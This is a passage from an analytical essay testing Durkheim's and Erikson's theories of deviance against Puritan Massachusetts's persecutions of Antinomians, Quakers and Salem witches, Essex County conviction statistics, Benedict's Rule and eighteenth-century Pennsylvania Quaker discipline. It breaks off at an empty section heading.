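Recent work puts more weight on individuals. *Making Heretics*, by the historian Michael Winship, traces the dispute to personal agendas and the cumulative effect of short-term events, according to Princeton University Press's summary, which describes the minister Thomas Shepard as an angry heresy-hunter who kept it going. Erikson would have answered that people like Hutchinson turn up everywhere, and that the question is why Boston listened to her. But a popular preacher, a discontented congregation and a militant opponent may be enough to explain that, without any general uncertainty about the colony's purpose.

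### The Quakers

In 1656 two Quaker women sailed into Boston harbour. Officials arrested them before they could land, stripped them to look for marks of witchcraft, and burned their books in the market place. Eight or nine more missionaries soon joined them in jail. The authorities boarded up the windows so that nobody could talk to the prisoners, then put them all on outgoing ships. The colony had no law against being a Quaker yet, and the English Quaker George Bishop later complained that they had been punished without one.

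The Quakers believed that an inner light guided each person, which sounded much like Hutchinson's revelations. Mass Moments, a history project, reports that the idea that God might speak to individuals alarmed magistrates in Massachusetts and neighbouring Plymouth. But Erikson saw an important difference. Hutchinson had defended an older Puritanism that the colony was leaving behind, while the Quakers stood for a newer one that it refused to accept, in which the state would tolerate more than one religion.

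Erikson traced the colony's uncertainty to events in England. The colonists had meant Massachusetts to be a model for English Puritans, and when those Puritans won the Civil War in the 1640s, the colonists expected them to copy it. But Oliver Cromwell's soldiers came home willing to tolerate almost any Protestant opinion. The historian Perry Miller, whom Erikson followed closely, compared the colonists to an actor who strides on stage to find the theatre empty. Winthrop and Cotton had died, immigration had almost stopped, and the new governor, John Endicott, was a much harsher man. Refusing to tolerate dissenters was nearly the only thing that still set New England apart, so the colonists emphasized it.

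The General Court passed a series of laws against Quakers, beginning in October 1656. *An Act made at a General Court Held at Boston*, reproduced by Famous Trials, set a fine of forty shillings for every hour that anyone knowingly sheltered a Quaker, and ordered that a male Quaker who came back after punishment should lose an ear. Other penalties included whipping and prison. In 1658 the commissioners representing the New England colonies urged each colony to execute Quakers who returned from banishment. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian publisher critical of the Puritan state, only Massachusetts followed this advice.

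*Quakers executed for religious beliefs* (2010) recounts that the court hanged William Robinson and Marmaduke Stevenson in 1659 under a law it had passed the year before. It hanged Mary Dyer in 1660 and William Leddra in 1661. Dyer was involved in both of the first two persecutions. She and her husband had joined the Boston church soon after they emigrated in about 1635, and the City of Boston's *Notes from the Archives* records that they became involved in the Antinomian dispute within a year.

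The hangings didn't keep Quakers out. According to the Massachusetts Archives, more Quakers came to protest as the punishments grew harsher, first a few and then many. Besides the four who died, dozens went to prison. Erikson expected something like this, since he thought that once a community drew a battle line, people would swarm to it. But if harsher punishment attracts offenders, the government was helping to produce the deviance it punished.

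The punishments, though public, also failed to set a lasting limit on what the colony would tolerate. Charles II ordered the executions to stop in 1661, and the persecution faded over the next few decades. A defender of the usefulness claim could argue that the hangings united the Puritans who stayed loyal, but would need evidence from those Puritans.

Plymouth fined, whipped and banished Quakers but apparently never maimed or killed any. Its Puritans had lost their English audience too, so that loss alone can't explain the hangings in Boston. Perhaps Massachusetts suffered more from it because its ambitions had been larger, or perhaps the difference was simply Endicott's leadership.

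### The witches of Salem

In early 1692 several girls in Salem Village, a farming district outside the port of Salem, began to have fits and said that witches were tormenting them. The accusations spread to nearly two hundred people across the region. A special court hanged nineteen of them between June and September. One man was crushed to death under heavy stones for refusing to plead, and several suspects died in jail. The governor closed the court in October, and within five years the colony had held a day of fasting to repent.

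Erikson argued that each of his three crime waves followed a period of unsettling change, and Massachusetts had gone through several such changes before the third. In 1684 an English court annulled the charter on which its government rested. James II then sent a royal governor, whom the colonists overthrew in 1689. A new charter formally ended the rule of the saints by giving the vote to men with enough property, whether or not a church had accepted them, and requiring the colony to tolerate other Protestants. It arrived in May 1692, when the jails were already filling with witchcraft suspects.

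In *Coming to Terms with the Salem Witch Trials*, John Murrin treats Salem as the last major upheaval in a series that had shaken the English Atlantic world since the early 1670s. One of these, King Philip's War of 1675–76, devastated New England, as the colonists and an alliance of Indian peoples massacred each other.

Historians have offered many other explanations. Harvard Magazine's *The Salem Witch Trials* counts at least a dozen major studies since the mid-1960s, each with a different angle. In the best-known rival account, *Salem Possessed* (1974), Paul Boyer and Stephen Nissenbaum argued that the accusations grew out of a feud within the village. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, people near the road to the port profited from its trade, while farmers in the north-west of the village were hemmed in and regarded the port as an alien influence. The village was notorious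 for its factions by 1692, and it had no proper town government to settle their disputes.

The feud can explain why the accusations began in one village, which a boundary crisis cannot, because all of Massachusetts had lost its charter. The feud does less to explain why the accusations spread so far, or why they began in 1692 and not ten years earlier.

Mary Beth Norton's *In the Devil's Snare* (2002) connects the Salem trials to the frontier, where English settlers were again fighting the French and their Indian allies. She argues that the war explains why the outbreak grew so large, according to Christianity Today's *What Happened in Salem?*. Some of the accusers had fled from Indian attacks, and colonists who had failed to win the war could blame a conspiracy between Indians and witches. The same article calls her work probably the most important contribution since Boyer and Nissenbaum.

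Reviewers have found gaps in Norton's case. Carol Karlsen, in *Devils Shape Good Men*, praised the book's research but thought that Norton had forced a good deal of evidence into a framework it did not fit. *The Christian Century* noted that only half of the twenty accusers Norton lists had explicit connections with the northern frontier. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the accusers' neighbours had such connections, since half would be a striking proportion if refugees were rare in the area.

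Other theories have been received less well. A second reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought little of the historian John Demos's suggestion that people who believed themselves bewitched were projecting an infant's rage against its mother on to witches, and was almost as doubtful about a theory that fungus-infected rye had poisoned the village.

The war and the feud are compatible with a boundary crisis. War brings the sort of outside adversary that Erikson had in mind, and a village that can't settle its quarrels may well be unsure what it stands for. But this flexibility counts against the theory as much as for it, because if a lost charter, a frontier war and a parish feud would each have qualified as the crisis, the trials can't show that Erikson picked the right one.

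His own choice also had a historical context. A review in *Reading Religion* of *Switching Sides*, a study of how scholars have written about Salem, groups him with other postwar authors who stressed Puritan intolerance, including the playwright Arthur Miller. They wrote during the McCarthy investigations or in the years after, so it is not surprising that they saw the Salem of 1692 as a community hunting for enemies.

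### Whether the crises came first

To test the theory fairly, a historian would have to identify the boundary crises without using the persecutions as evidence of them. Erikson did this unevenly. The Civil War in England and the loss of the charter can easily be dated without looking at the trials, but he inferred much of the uncertainty of 1636 from the dispute itself, including the confusion at Hutchinson's trial. The dispute therefore can't also count as proof that uncertainty leads to persecution.

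It would also help to list the colony's shocks and check what followed each one. King Philip's War threatened the colony's existence, but the Salem witch hunt came sixteen years later. The colony lost its charter eight years before Salem. The return of the monarchy in 1660 was a disaster for a Puritan colony, and by Erikson's reasoning it should have brought more persecution. Instead, the hangings of Quakers ended within a year, because the new king had the power to stop them. The theory sets no limit on how long after a crisis a persecution may come, so it can link almost any persecution to some earlier crisis.

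The opposite check is to look for persecutions without an obvious crisis. Massachusetts banished the minister Roger Williams in 1635 and whipped the Baptist Obadiah Holmes in 1651, both outside the three waves. This check is harder to assess because "crime wave" is loosely defined. If a burst of alarm counts as one, whether or not the number of offenders rises, a determined reader could find a crime wave in most decades.

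Massachusetts twice hunted for enemies at home while it was fighting outsiders. This counts against the concession about war, since a colony should have less need to persecute its own members if a war already marks its boundaries. The Antinomian dispute overlapped with the Pequot War, when, according to the *Afterword* (2024) to a study of Puritan violence, the colonists believed that God was with them every step of the way. The Salem trials overlapped with the war on the northern frontier. These overlaps suggest that fear spreads between enemies abroad and enemies at home. Written rules don't seem to have replaced persecution either, since the colony published a full code of law in 1648 and both of its deadlier persecutions came later.

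Erikson openly treated the Puritans as an example of human life everywhere, and he accepted that the value of his approach depended on whether it helped to explain other peoples. Three episodes from one colony, chosen because they were dramatic, can illustrate a theory but do little to confirm it. Later researchers have tried to measure the threat to a group separately from the punishments it imposes, in a political purge, in lynchings and in the laboratory.

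Even if the boundary crisis is real, it is a different mechanism from the one in Durkheim's monastery, which had no serious crime. Nothing in the three episodes suggests that Massachusetts had run short of ordinary crime. Its rulers also considered Hutchinson's opinions, the Quakers' inner light and a pact with the Devil to be among the worst offences, not minor faults. The persecutions therefore don't support the replacement claim.

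The persecutions do show a community excluding whole sets of beliefs, and not only people who had done something wrong. The Quakers are the clearest case, because under the law of 1658 a Quaker could be executed for returning to Boston. Yet the community later let Quakers stay without first coming to agree with them. The order that stopped the hangings came from a king most of the colony's leaders would have preferred not to have.

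## Counting offenders in Essex County and Plymouth Colony

The three persecutions were exceptional, but a claim about how many people a community punishes also has to hold in ordinary years. Erikson therefore looked for constancy in the routine work of a county court, which fined people for drunkenness, slander and missing church during the same decades.

### Why the number might stay the same

Erikson expected the number of offenders to stay constant because courts, cells and hospital beds have limited capacity. He believed that the money and staff a community assigns to them change little over time, so official counts of offenders mostly reflect that capacity.

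On its own, a limit on cell space would make a steady crime rate an artefact, because full cells would keep the count flat even if conduct got much better or much worse. But Erikson also expected legal and psychiatric definitions to stretch or shrink to fit the room available. He called this "a kind of inverted Parkinson's law", after the adage that work expands to fill the time available for it.

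Most of his examples came from his own day. A mental hospital with a long waiting list discharges its patients sooner, and one that is short of patients asks local doctors for more referrals. Judges who believe in deterrence pass harsher sentences when crime seems to be rising and milder ones when it doesn't. This suggested to him that they want to keep crime within bounds and do not expect to end it. The hospital is the better example, because the number of beds limits the number of patients. The judges may just be reacting to public alarm, and their harsher sentences will fill the cells faster if they are prison terms.

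The argument also has a gap, because the constancy claim is about offenders' share of the population, while a fixed number of constables and cells would hold only their number steady. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can deal with 40 offenders, and it grows to 2,000 without hiring anyone. The share falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. To keep the share the same, the town has to add constables and courts as fast as it adds people. That is plausible, but Erikson did not argue for it, and the county he studied was growing fast.

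### What the court recorded

The Essex County Court served the north-eastern corner of Massachusetts, including Salem and Ipswich. It first sat in 1636, and by the early 1650s it dealt with nearly every offence in the county not punishable by death, banishment or loss of a limb. According to the *Records and Files of the Quarterly Courts of Essex County, Massachusetts*, the magistrates at Ipswich in May 1664 ordered William Nelson, who had stolen six pieces of beef, to pay the owner twelve shillings and sit in the stocks for an hour. They also fined several men for breach of the peace. In other sessions, the court fined Francis Usselton for cursing a neighbour's pig and a married woman for wearing a silk hood. It also gave a man who lived alone six weeks to move in with an orderly family.

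Erikson went through the entries from 1651 to 1680, made out a card for each offender and grouped the results into six five-year periods. For each period, he calculated the number of convictions per 100 inhabitants (the conviction rate) and the number of different people convicted per 100 inhabitants (the offender rate). A man with twelve convictions between 1652 and 1655 counts as twelve convictions but only one offender. A man convicted once in 1653 and once in 1657 counts as an offender in both periods.

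When the magistrates convicted someone of several offences at once, Erikson recorded only the most serious one. At the Ipswich session of 1664 they fined Caleb Kimball for striking Symon Tuttle and for breach of the peace, which would count as one conviction under this rule, not two. The conviction rate therefore depends partly on how the court grouped offences into cases. This grouping doesn't affect the offender rate, which is one reason to trust it more.

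Neither figure is reliable if many offenders appeared before other courts. *A Guide to the Court Records of Early Massachusetts* describes how jurisdictions shifted often and the colony kept reorganising its courts. Erikson started his count in 1651 because the county court had a clear jurisdiction of its own by then. He estimated that the colony's highest court heard only about one criminal case a year from Essex, and cited a study of church records showing that the county's churches tried just 29 offences in almost sixty years.

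He also argued that few offenders escaped notice, since the towns were small and every settler had a duty to watch the neighbours. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. When a minister reported his son for seditious remarks in private, the magistrates declined to question the son because they did not want a father to accuse him in public, and preferred to look for other evidence. This discretion does not invalidate the count, since deviance is what a group penalises, but it shows how a quota could operate, with magistrates dropping more cases in a busy year.

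### One steady rate and one unsteady one

The results of Erikson's count were as follows, with both rates per 100 inhabitants:

| Period | Estimated population | Convictions | Conviction rate | Offenders | Offender rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–55 | 4,500 | 190 | 4.22 | 161 | 3.60 |
| 1656–60 | 5,200 | 275 | 5.29 | 182 | 3.50 |
| 1661–65 | 6,100 | 394 | 6.46 | 222 | 3.64 |
| 1666–70 | 7,300 | 393 | 5.38 | 257 | 3.52 |
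| 1671–75 | 8,900 | 391 | 4.38 | 324 | 3.64 |
| 1676–80 | 7,500 | 311 | 4.15 | 269 | 3.58 |

The conviction rate rose by half and then fell back, and Erikson acknowledged that this hardly supported the idea of stability. The highest offender rate, however, was only 4 per cent above the lowest, although the population nearly doubled between the first period and the fifth. In every period the court convicted about one in 28 inhabitants, counting children.

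The two rates differ because some people went to court repeatedly. There were 1.2 convictions per offender in the early 1650s, almost 1.8 ten years later, and 1.2 again by the late 1670s. Quakers accounted for nearly all of the difference.

### The Quakers and the missing offenders

Erikson found 51 people in the records who probably had Quaker sympathies. Together they had 383 convictions, 364 of them for crimes against the church, almost always absence from worship. Historic Ipswich's *Persecution of Quakers by the Puritans* (2022) describes the case of Samuel Shattuck, whom the court fined in September 1658 after a constable caught him at a Quaker meeting on two Sundays. Anyone who refused on principle to go to church could break the law every week. In 1661–65 the Quaker offenders averaged about four convictions each.

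Taking the Quakers out of the figures flattens the hump in the conviction rate, as one would expect. It also opens up a dip in the offender rate:

| Period | Quaker convictions | Conviction rate without Quakers | Offender rate without Quakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–55 | 2 | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| 1656–60 | 89 | 3.58 | 2.63 |
| 1661–65 | 183 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| 1666–70 | 103 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| 1671–75 | 4 | 4.35 | 3.61 |
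| 1676–80 | 2 | 4.12 | 3.56 |

These rates imply that about 45 Quakers joined the list of offenders in 1656–60, while the number of other offenders fell from 160 to 137. If the rest of the county had kept offending at its earlier rate, there would have been about 185 non-Quaker offenders. The 45 Quakers therefore nearly made up for the shortfall of roughly 48.

One explanation Erikson considered was that the Quakers were troublemakers by temperament who would have committed other offences if the new heresy had not come along. In that case the county had its usual offenders, and only their offence had changed. He thought this unlikely because the 51 Quakers had almost clean records before and after the crisis. One was sentenced in 1648 for an offence the clerk did not specify, and there are only two passing signs of further trouble between 1676 and 1682. Even during the crisis they committed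 hardly any offences unconnected with their religion.

He preferred the second explanation, that a change in the political climate brought the Quakers into court and they took the place of other people. He admitted that "displaced" was a figure of speech, since he did not know what had happened to the others. The court might have been so alarmed by the Quakers that it overlooked matters it would normally have punished, or the excitement might have made other potential offenders less inclined to misbehave. The capacity argument requires the first possibility, in which the magistrates rationed their attention. If people simply behaved better for a few years, the court need not have changed its standards at all.

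The timing only partly supports the idea that the court was overworked. Quaker convictions doubled between 1656–60 and 1661–65, so an overworked court should have overlooked more of its other business in the second period. Among everyone else, the conviction rate did fall a little further, but the offender rate had already begun to recover.

Convictions for fornication, a category that included married couples whose first child arrived too soon after the wedding, fell from 0.78 per 100 inhabitants in 1651–55 to 0.44 in 1661–65. They rose again once the Quakers had gone, a pattern Erikson noticed but could not explain. Offences against property and persons, such as theft, assault and slander, were slightly more frequent at the height of the crisis than before it. The largest fall was in the category he labelled "other", from 1.29 to 0.88 to 0.67 over the first three periods. This category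 combines rare offences with convictions for which the clerk forgot to record the crime. It accounted for about two-thirds of the initial drop in non-Quaker convictions, so we can't tell from the records what most of the missing offenders would have done.

### How much the flat line depends on guesswork

Nobody took a census of Essex County in these years. For the colony as a whole, Erikson used estimates for 1639, 1654, 1665 and 1673 that Joseph Felt had pieced together from old records and published in 1845. He filled in the years between by assuming steady growth. He then estimated the population of Essex from the county's share of each colony levy of men or money, assuming that officials had set these shares by population. Essex's share was 29 per cent in 1645, 25 per cent in 1675 and 18 per cent in 1685. No levy survives from the thirty years after 1645, so he lowered the share by one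 percentage point from each period to the next.

The population was harder to estimate for the last period because King Philip's War killed many colonists in 1675–76 and drove others away, and Essex suffered badly. Erikson assumed that the colony had no more people in 1678 than in 1673, and he put Essex's share at 21 per cent. He described his allowance for the war as a guess.

The offender rate for the last period, when the court convicted 269 people, depends heavily on the guess that Essex had 21 per cent of the colony's 35,650 inhabitants. That share gives a population of about 7,500 and a rate of 3.6 per hundred inhabitants. If Essex still had 25 per cent, as in 1675, its population was 8,900 and the rate was 3.0. If it already had 18 per cent, as in 1685, its population was 6,400 and the rate was 4.2. A straight line between the levies of 1675 and 1685 gives a share of just under 23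 per cent and a rate of 3.3. The figure of 21 per cent is reasonable, since a war would make the share drop suddenly, but nothing in the appendix shows whether Erikson settled on it before or after he counted the offenders.

Erikson's population figure for the third period also seems slightly too high. Steady growth between Felt's figures for 1654 and 1665 would give the colony about 22,100 people in 1663, but Erikson uses 22,800, the figure for 1664. Correcting this would raise the offender rate from 3.64 to 3.72. That increase is very small compared with the changes in the conviction rate, but it is more than half the difference between the highest and lowest offender rates in the table.

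The offender rate also depends on matching each conviction to the right person. The clerks spelled Francis Usselton's name in at least fourteen ways. They recorded seven convictions under the name John Brown between 1656 and 1681, but an entry from 1679 shows that three generations of the family shared that name. Because the offences fell into two groups nearly twenty years apart, Erikson inferred that they belonged to two generations, and other sources confirmed it. The same reasoning would have wrongly split Giles Corey into two people. He had three convictions in the 1640s and two in the 1670s, and later became famous as the suspect crushed to death at Salem.

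The offender rate counts each person once in each five-year period, so confusing two people affects it only within a period, as when a father and son with the same name both appear in court in 1662. It makes no difference whether the John Brown of the 1650s was also the John Brown of the 1670s. Still, nine mistakes within 1661–65 would be enough to move the rate from the top of its range to the bottom.

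Even with perfect records, the conviction rate would probably have varied more. If every inhabitant had the same 3.6 per cent chance of a conviction in each period, luck alone would typically move the rate by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points in a county this small. Six rates this close together would occur only about once in 300 tries. A defender of the constancy claim might take this as support, because a court that kept to a quota would produce less variation than chance does. A core of habitual offenders convicted in period after period would have a similar effect.

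But neither a quota nor a core of habitual offenders could cancel out mistakes in the population estimates, some of which were very probably larger than 4 per cent. Most likely, the real offender rate varied more than the table shows and the errors happened to smooth it out, though the rate may still have been fairly stable.

### Counting people or counting cases

Erikson set out to find whether the volume of deviance stayed constant. The number of convictions varied, so he counted offenders, and that number did stay constant. Using two measures gave the claim two chances to pass. There is nothing wrong with trying both, but choosing one in advance would have made the test stricter.

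His argument about capacity better supports counting cases than counting offenders. A court spends its time on cases, so a Quaker who comes before it ten times takes up about as much of its time as ten people who each come once. Prison cells and hospital beds do limit how many people can be held, but a fine or an hour in the stocks requires neither.

The court also had spare capacity. It recorded 394 convictions in 1661–65, about twice as many as ten years earlier, though the population had grown by only about a third. Erikson recognised that the constables must have been much busier than usual, and that the link between capacity and the number of offenders was less simple than it first appeared. If the magistrates could double their convictions when they were worried about Quakers, a shortage of court time does not explain why they convicted fewer other people.

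The raw numbers show a pattern that fits the capacity argument better, though he did not remark on it. The court recorded 394 convictions in the third period, 393 in the fourth and 391 in the fifth. Over those fifteen years, Quaker convictions fell from 183 to 103 to 4, while convictions of other people rose by almost as much, from 211 to 290 to 387. Perhaps the court had expanded its capacity to deal with the Quakers and then found other offenders to fill it.

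This is suggestive, but population growth alone would have produced a little more than half of the rise in other convictions. The total then dropped to 311 in the years that included the war. If a court holds its number of convictions steady while the population grows, the conviction rate must fall, as it did here, so evidence for a fixed capacity would count against a constant share.

A stronger case would need evidence of the process that keeps the number of offenders steady. *Functional research on deviance*, a critique of studies that claim to follow Durkheim, assesses them by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's model of a functional explanation. In that model, a disturbance to the useful effects of a practice must set off a response that restores them. The critique concludes that the studies' data are either inadequate for testing such a model or omit a crucial part of it. In Essex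 the missing part would be evidence that magistrates dropped cases because the Quakers had arrived, or looked for new cases because the Quakers had left. Records of complaints that never led to a trial might supply this evidence, if enough survive.

Erikson claimed less for his figures than some later readers did. He wrote that he was only seeing whether the idea of constancy made sense when applied to real records, not testing it, and he described his evidence as "thin strands" tied around a heavy theoretical package. He concluded that the offender rate seemed to have stayed quite stable in one region during one period. He added that it would be necessary to consider whether societies "need" a quota of deviance only if other communities showed the same pattern.

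### Plymouth and after

Plymouth Colony was a natural place to look for the same pattern because its settlers were also Puritans and had lived on the same coast ten years longer. In 1985 two sociologists at Virginia Tech published figures for the whole colony from 1633 to 1679, a series one and a half times as long as the one for Essex. They agreed that the Essex offender rate was remarkably stable but considered a single county a very limited test. They found that the Plymouth record was better described as changing than as constant, and concluded that the hypothesis needed rethinking.

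Some change was to be expected, because Plymouth had only a few hundred settlers in 1633. At the Essex rate, a settlement of 500 people would produce 18 offenders in five years, and chance alone could easily make that 12 or 24. Swings in the early decades are therefore weaker evidence against Erikson's theory than a lasting rise or fall would be. But small numbers do little to defend the theory, because he intended it to fit families and small groups as well as nations. If constancy appears only in populations large enough to smooth out chance, no one could detect a quota in a small community.

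Eighteenth-century figures show how much can depend on the choice of measure. In one series for the whole of Massachusetts, prosecutions fell by about a quarter between 1725 and 1745, from 12.5 to 9.2 per 100,000 inhabitants, while convictions rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3. Someone could use the convictions to argue that the level of offending stayed roughly constant, or the prosecutions to argue that it didn't. Either argument would be weak, since those conviction rates amount to about five convictions in 1725 and nine in 1745.

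## Faults and penalties among monks and Quakers

Essex County and Plymouth had plenty of thieves and brawlers, so we cannot learn from them what people do once serious crime has almost disappeared. Durkheim imagined his community of saints as a perfect cloister, so monasteries are the obvious place to look for one. Monks have given up ordinary life in order to be good, and they live under an abbot who can punish them. The Quakers of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania are a second case. They had families and businesses and lived among people of other faiths, but they held one another to rules much stricter than the colony's laws, and they kept minutes of their meetings.

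### Benedict's steps of correction

Benedict of Nursia, an Italian abbot, wrote his Rule in the sixth century, and it later became the standard for monks in western Europe. *The Rule of Saint Benedict* (1981), a modern edition and translation, has 73 short chapters, and about a dozen deal mainly with faults and how to correct them.

Most of the monks' faults are small, such as coming late to prayers or meals, misreading a psalm, breaking a tool, talking after the last service of the day, or eating out while on an errand. Grumbling comes up repeatedly. Benedict was especially hard on private property, which he called a "most evil practice". His examples are a book, writing tablets and a stylus, and he told abbots to inspect the monks' beds for such things.

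For a monk who grumbles, or who is stubborn, proud or disobedient, he set out a series of steps:

1. Senior monks warn him twice in private.
2. If he does not improve, they rebuke him in front of everyone.
3. The abbot then excommunicates him, which here means cutting him off from the shared life of the house. For a lesser fault he eats alone, after the others, and may not lead a psalm. For a serious one he also loses his place at prayers and works alone, and any monk who speaks to him without permission receives the same punishment.
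4. If that fails, he is beaten with a rod. (A monk who would not understand excommunication gets a beating in its place.)
5. The abbot and all the monks pray for him.
6. As a last resort, the abbot expels him, so that "one diseased sheep" does not infect the flock.

A monk who leaves the monastery can come back three times, starting each time from the lowest place. After that he can never return.

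In principle, a monk could lose his home for complaining about the colour of his clothes and refusing to stop. Benedict did not generally treat small faults as crimes, though this case resembles Durkheim's cloister. He wanted the opening psalm of the night service said slowly to give latecomers time to arrive. Anyone who still came late had to stand in the last place, where the others could see him. Benedict preferred this to shutting him out, because a monk left outside might go back to bed. A monk who was late for meals was reproved twice before he had to eat alone without his wine. One who made a mistake in a psalm had only to humble himself on the spot, though a child was whipped for the same mistake.

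A monk moves from one penalty to the next mainly because he refuses to change. A grumbler who stops after the first warning faces no further penalty. A monk who breaks a dish and admits it makes amends, but he is punished more harshly if another monk has to report it. Durkheim expected the fault itself to scandalise the saints, whereas Benedict worried more about the monk who defends what he has done. A community can punish defiance severely without thinking the original fault was grave.

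The Rule also fits poorly with Durkheim's 1901 essay, which implies that pity should do little to soften the punishment of offences against God. Lateness for prayers is almost purely an offence against God, yet the penalty is only embarrassment. Benedict told the abbot to send wise older monks to console an excommunicated man in secret, and reminded him that he had taken on "care of the sick, not tyranny over the healthy".

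Nothing in Benedict's Rule shows penalties growing as conduct improved. In two places he lowered the standard because he thought monks had become weaker. He had read that monks should not drink wine at all, but the monks of his own day could not be convinced, so he allowed them about half a bottle a day. He asked them to recite all 150 psalms each week, though he believed earlier monks had done so in a day. A community that relaxes its rules when its members fall short may well tighten them when they improve, but the Rule gives evidence only of the relaxing.

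### What monks did with the Rule

A written rule is poor evidence of how often monks enforced it. Medieval monks held a regular meeting, the chapter of faults, at which they confessed breaches of the Rule or accused one another, and the superior set penances. These meetings show that correction was routine. But they were private and left little to count, so historians can't use them to calculate a monastic equivalent of Erikson's offender rate.

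Inspections left better records. Eudes Rigaud, who became archbishop of Rouen in 1248, spent about twenty years visiting the religious houses of Normandy and kept a register of their faults. He found healthy monks eating meat, monks with their own money, and monks who ignored the rule of silence. He also found drunkards and men who had affairs with women, and on later visits he often found the same faults again.

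The register probably makes the monasteries seem worse than they were, because an inspector looks for trouble. Even so, serious offences still occurred, and in some houses small faults had become habits that nobody corrected until the archbishop arrived. The monks were therefore not saintly enough to test Durkheim's claim that trivial faults would cause an uproar in a community free of serious offences.

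### How Quakers dealt with offenders

Massachusetts had hanged some Quakers, also called Friends, before they got a colony of their own when William Penn founded Pennsylvania in the early 1680s. Their local business body, the monthly meeting, looked after the poor, approved marriages and disciplined members.

The historian Jack Marietta coded the discipline cases of Pennsylvania's Quaker meetings from 1682 to 1776 by date, offence and outcome. His manuscript, *Records of Quaker Discipline in Pennsylvania, 1682-1776*, has more than thirty categories of offence. Some, such as larceny, assault and counterfeiting, were crimes anywhere. Few courts would have taken up others, such as gossip, gambling or attending someone else's irregular wedding. The historian Esther Sahle reports in *Marital Endogamy* (2021) that marriage offences led to more sanctions than any other kind in both Philadelphia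 and London.

A Quaker disciplinary case was supposed to start with a private word. If that failed, the meeting usually sent two members to find out the facts and urge the offender to repent. The offender could then hand in a paper condemning the act. Minutes from Gwynedd Friends Meeting in Pennsylvania include one from Hannah Foulke, who apologised in 1776 for marrying a non-member before a priest. Friends who refused to apologise faced disownment, which Swarthmore College's *Friends Historical Library collection of disownments* defines as the involuntary ending of membership. They could appeal to two higher meetings.

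Disownment was milder than the punishments Benedict's monks could face. The disowned lost the right to sit in business meetings, but they could still come to worship, and their relatives and customers did not have to shun them. Many later rejoined, usually after a year or more, and a few after fifteen or twenty. Quakers saw disownment as a public statement that the person's conduct was not that of a Quaker.

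Quaker standards could be stricter than the law's, as they were for the merchant William Griffitts. Sahle (2023), in *Legal Pluralism, Arbitration, and State Formation*, describes how a creditor's agent complained about him to the Philadelphia meeting in 1760. On the same day another creditor had him arrested for a debt of about £1,000. The next year the colony's Assembly, satisfied that he had paid all he could, passed an act that freed him from further claims. But the meeting continued to question him and disowned him for "imprudence" and for paying some creditors at the expense of others.

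This is very close to Durkheim's prediction about dishonest contracts and also fits his reply to Tarde about milder punishments. The authorities had arrested Griffitts and then forgiven him, while the meeting never did, though it only announced that he was no longer a Friend.

With a single top penalty, though, meetings could do little to distinguish small faults from terrible ones. The blog Quaker Ranter gives two examples from the minutes of Dartmouth, Massachusetts. In 1746 the meeting made some brothers apologise for allowing fiddling and dancing in their houses. In 1711 a Friend named Abigail Allen beat an enslaved African so badly that he died. Three years later the meeting accepted that she was sorry and took her back. A Friend who married an outsider and would not apologise could stay out much longer than she did. As in the monastery, much depended on whether the offender submitted.

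Allen's case also shows that Friends' respect for persons did not yet extend to everyone. Most early Quakers in the colonies accepted slavery. Four German settlers in Pennsylvania protested against it in 1688, but the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the regional body, waited until 1776 to tell local meetings to disown members who refused to free the people they held. Holding slaves had always been a grave fault, and Friends took almost a century to recognise it. The new offence is therefore not an example of saints becoming fussier about small faults, although it could look like one in a simple count of offences.

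### Why the penalties rose after 1750

From the 1750s the monthly meetings of London and Philadelphia imposed far more sanctions than before. Sahle, in *War and Political Crisis* (2021), attributes the increase to stricter standards and concludes that Friends' conduct had not declined. Fuller record-keeping may explain some of the increase. The Philadelphia minutes often took up a page a month or less in the seventeenth century and five or six pages by 1800, so later clerks might have recorded faults that earlier ones left out. But longer minutes alone would not explain why meetings became so anxious about their reputation in the same years.

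The replacement claim depends on serious offences having become rare beforehand, and the reformers didn't think they had. Sahle, in *The Quaker Reformation* (2021), describes ministers from Pennsylvania and London who crossed the Atlantic in the 1740s and 1750s and visited more than a thousand meetings. They reported drunkenness, extravagance, marriages to outsiders and even deism. The English visitors judged the discipline in Pennsylvania "weak & almost ruined". They wanted to restore the purity they believed the first Friends had enjoyed.

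So Friends became stricter because they thought their conduct was getting worse, whereas Durkheim's saints become stricter as their conduct improves. Tarde's observation that honest people turn severe when they see a fault spreading fits the Quakers better, although here the spread seems to have been largely in the reformers' minds. Durkheim could fairly answer that his fourth step predicts this, since unchanged behaviour starts to look like decay when people's feelings grow stronger. But that leaves open why the feelings grew, and nothing suggests that they did so because theft and brawling had become rare. Marietta's manuscript might settle the matter. The replacement claim would have some real support if cases of assault, fraud and larceny fell well before the marriage cases multiplied.

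Politics explains the timing better. London Quaker leaders were already lamenting in 1732 that the old way was "too much lost among us", and they published a collection of their advice on conduct in 1738, but sanctions did not rise sharply until about twenty years later. By then Friends in Pennsylvania were politically vulnerable. Immigration had reduced them to about 30 per cent of the population in the 1740s, according to Macmillan's *Religion and Politics*, and Scots-Irish settlers were demanding an aggressive policy towards the Indians that pacifists could not accept. Yet Quakers still dominated the Assembly, where their party had taken every contested seat from its main rival in 1740, and they were fighting Penn's son over taxes and currency, so people throughout the colony were watching their conduct.

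According to the meetings' own records, sanctions were meant to protect the Society's reputation. This differs from boundary maintenance as Erikson described it, because he was mainly interested in what punishment teaches the members of a group, and a Quaker disownment was also addressed to outsiders. The Quaker case resembles a boundary crisis more than it resembles the cloister. London is harder to explain this way, because Friends there had no colony to govern, although they may have felt that a scandal in Philadelphia reflected on them too. Concern for purity and concern for reputation would both lead to more sanctions, so the rise in sanctions can't show which mattered more. Marietta, in *The Reformation of American Quakerism, 1748-1783* (2007), treats the period as one in which Friends withdrew from mainstream American life. That seems more like a search for purity, since people who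 care only about their reputation among outsiders don't usually withdraw from them.

Erikson's argument about capacity might also explain the rise in sanctions, but the timing fits poorly. The Philadelphia meeting arbitrated 284 disputes between members from 1682 to 1772. Sahle found that this work declined from about 1720, as Friends took their disputes to the public courts. Elders with fewer disputes to settle would have had more time to enforce the rules on marriage. But sanctions should then have started to rise in the 1720s or 1730s, and a delay of thirty years is hard to explain.

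### Selection and exit

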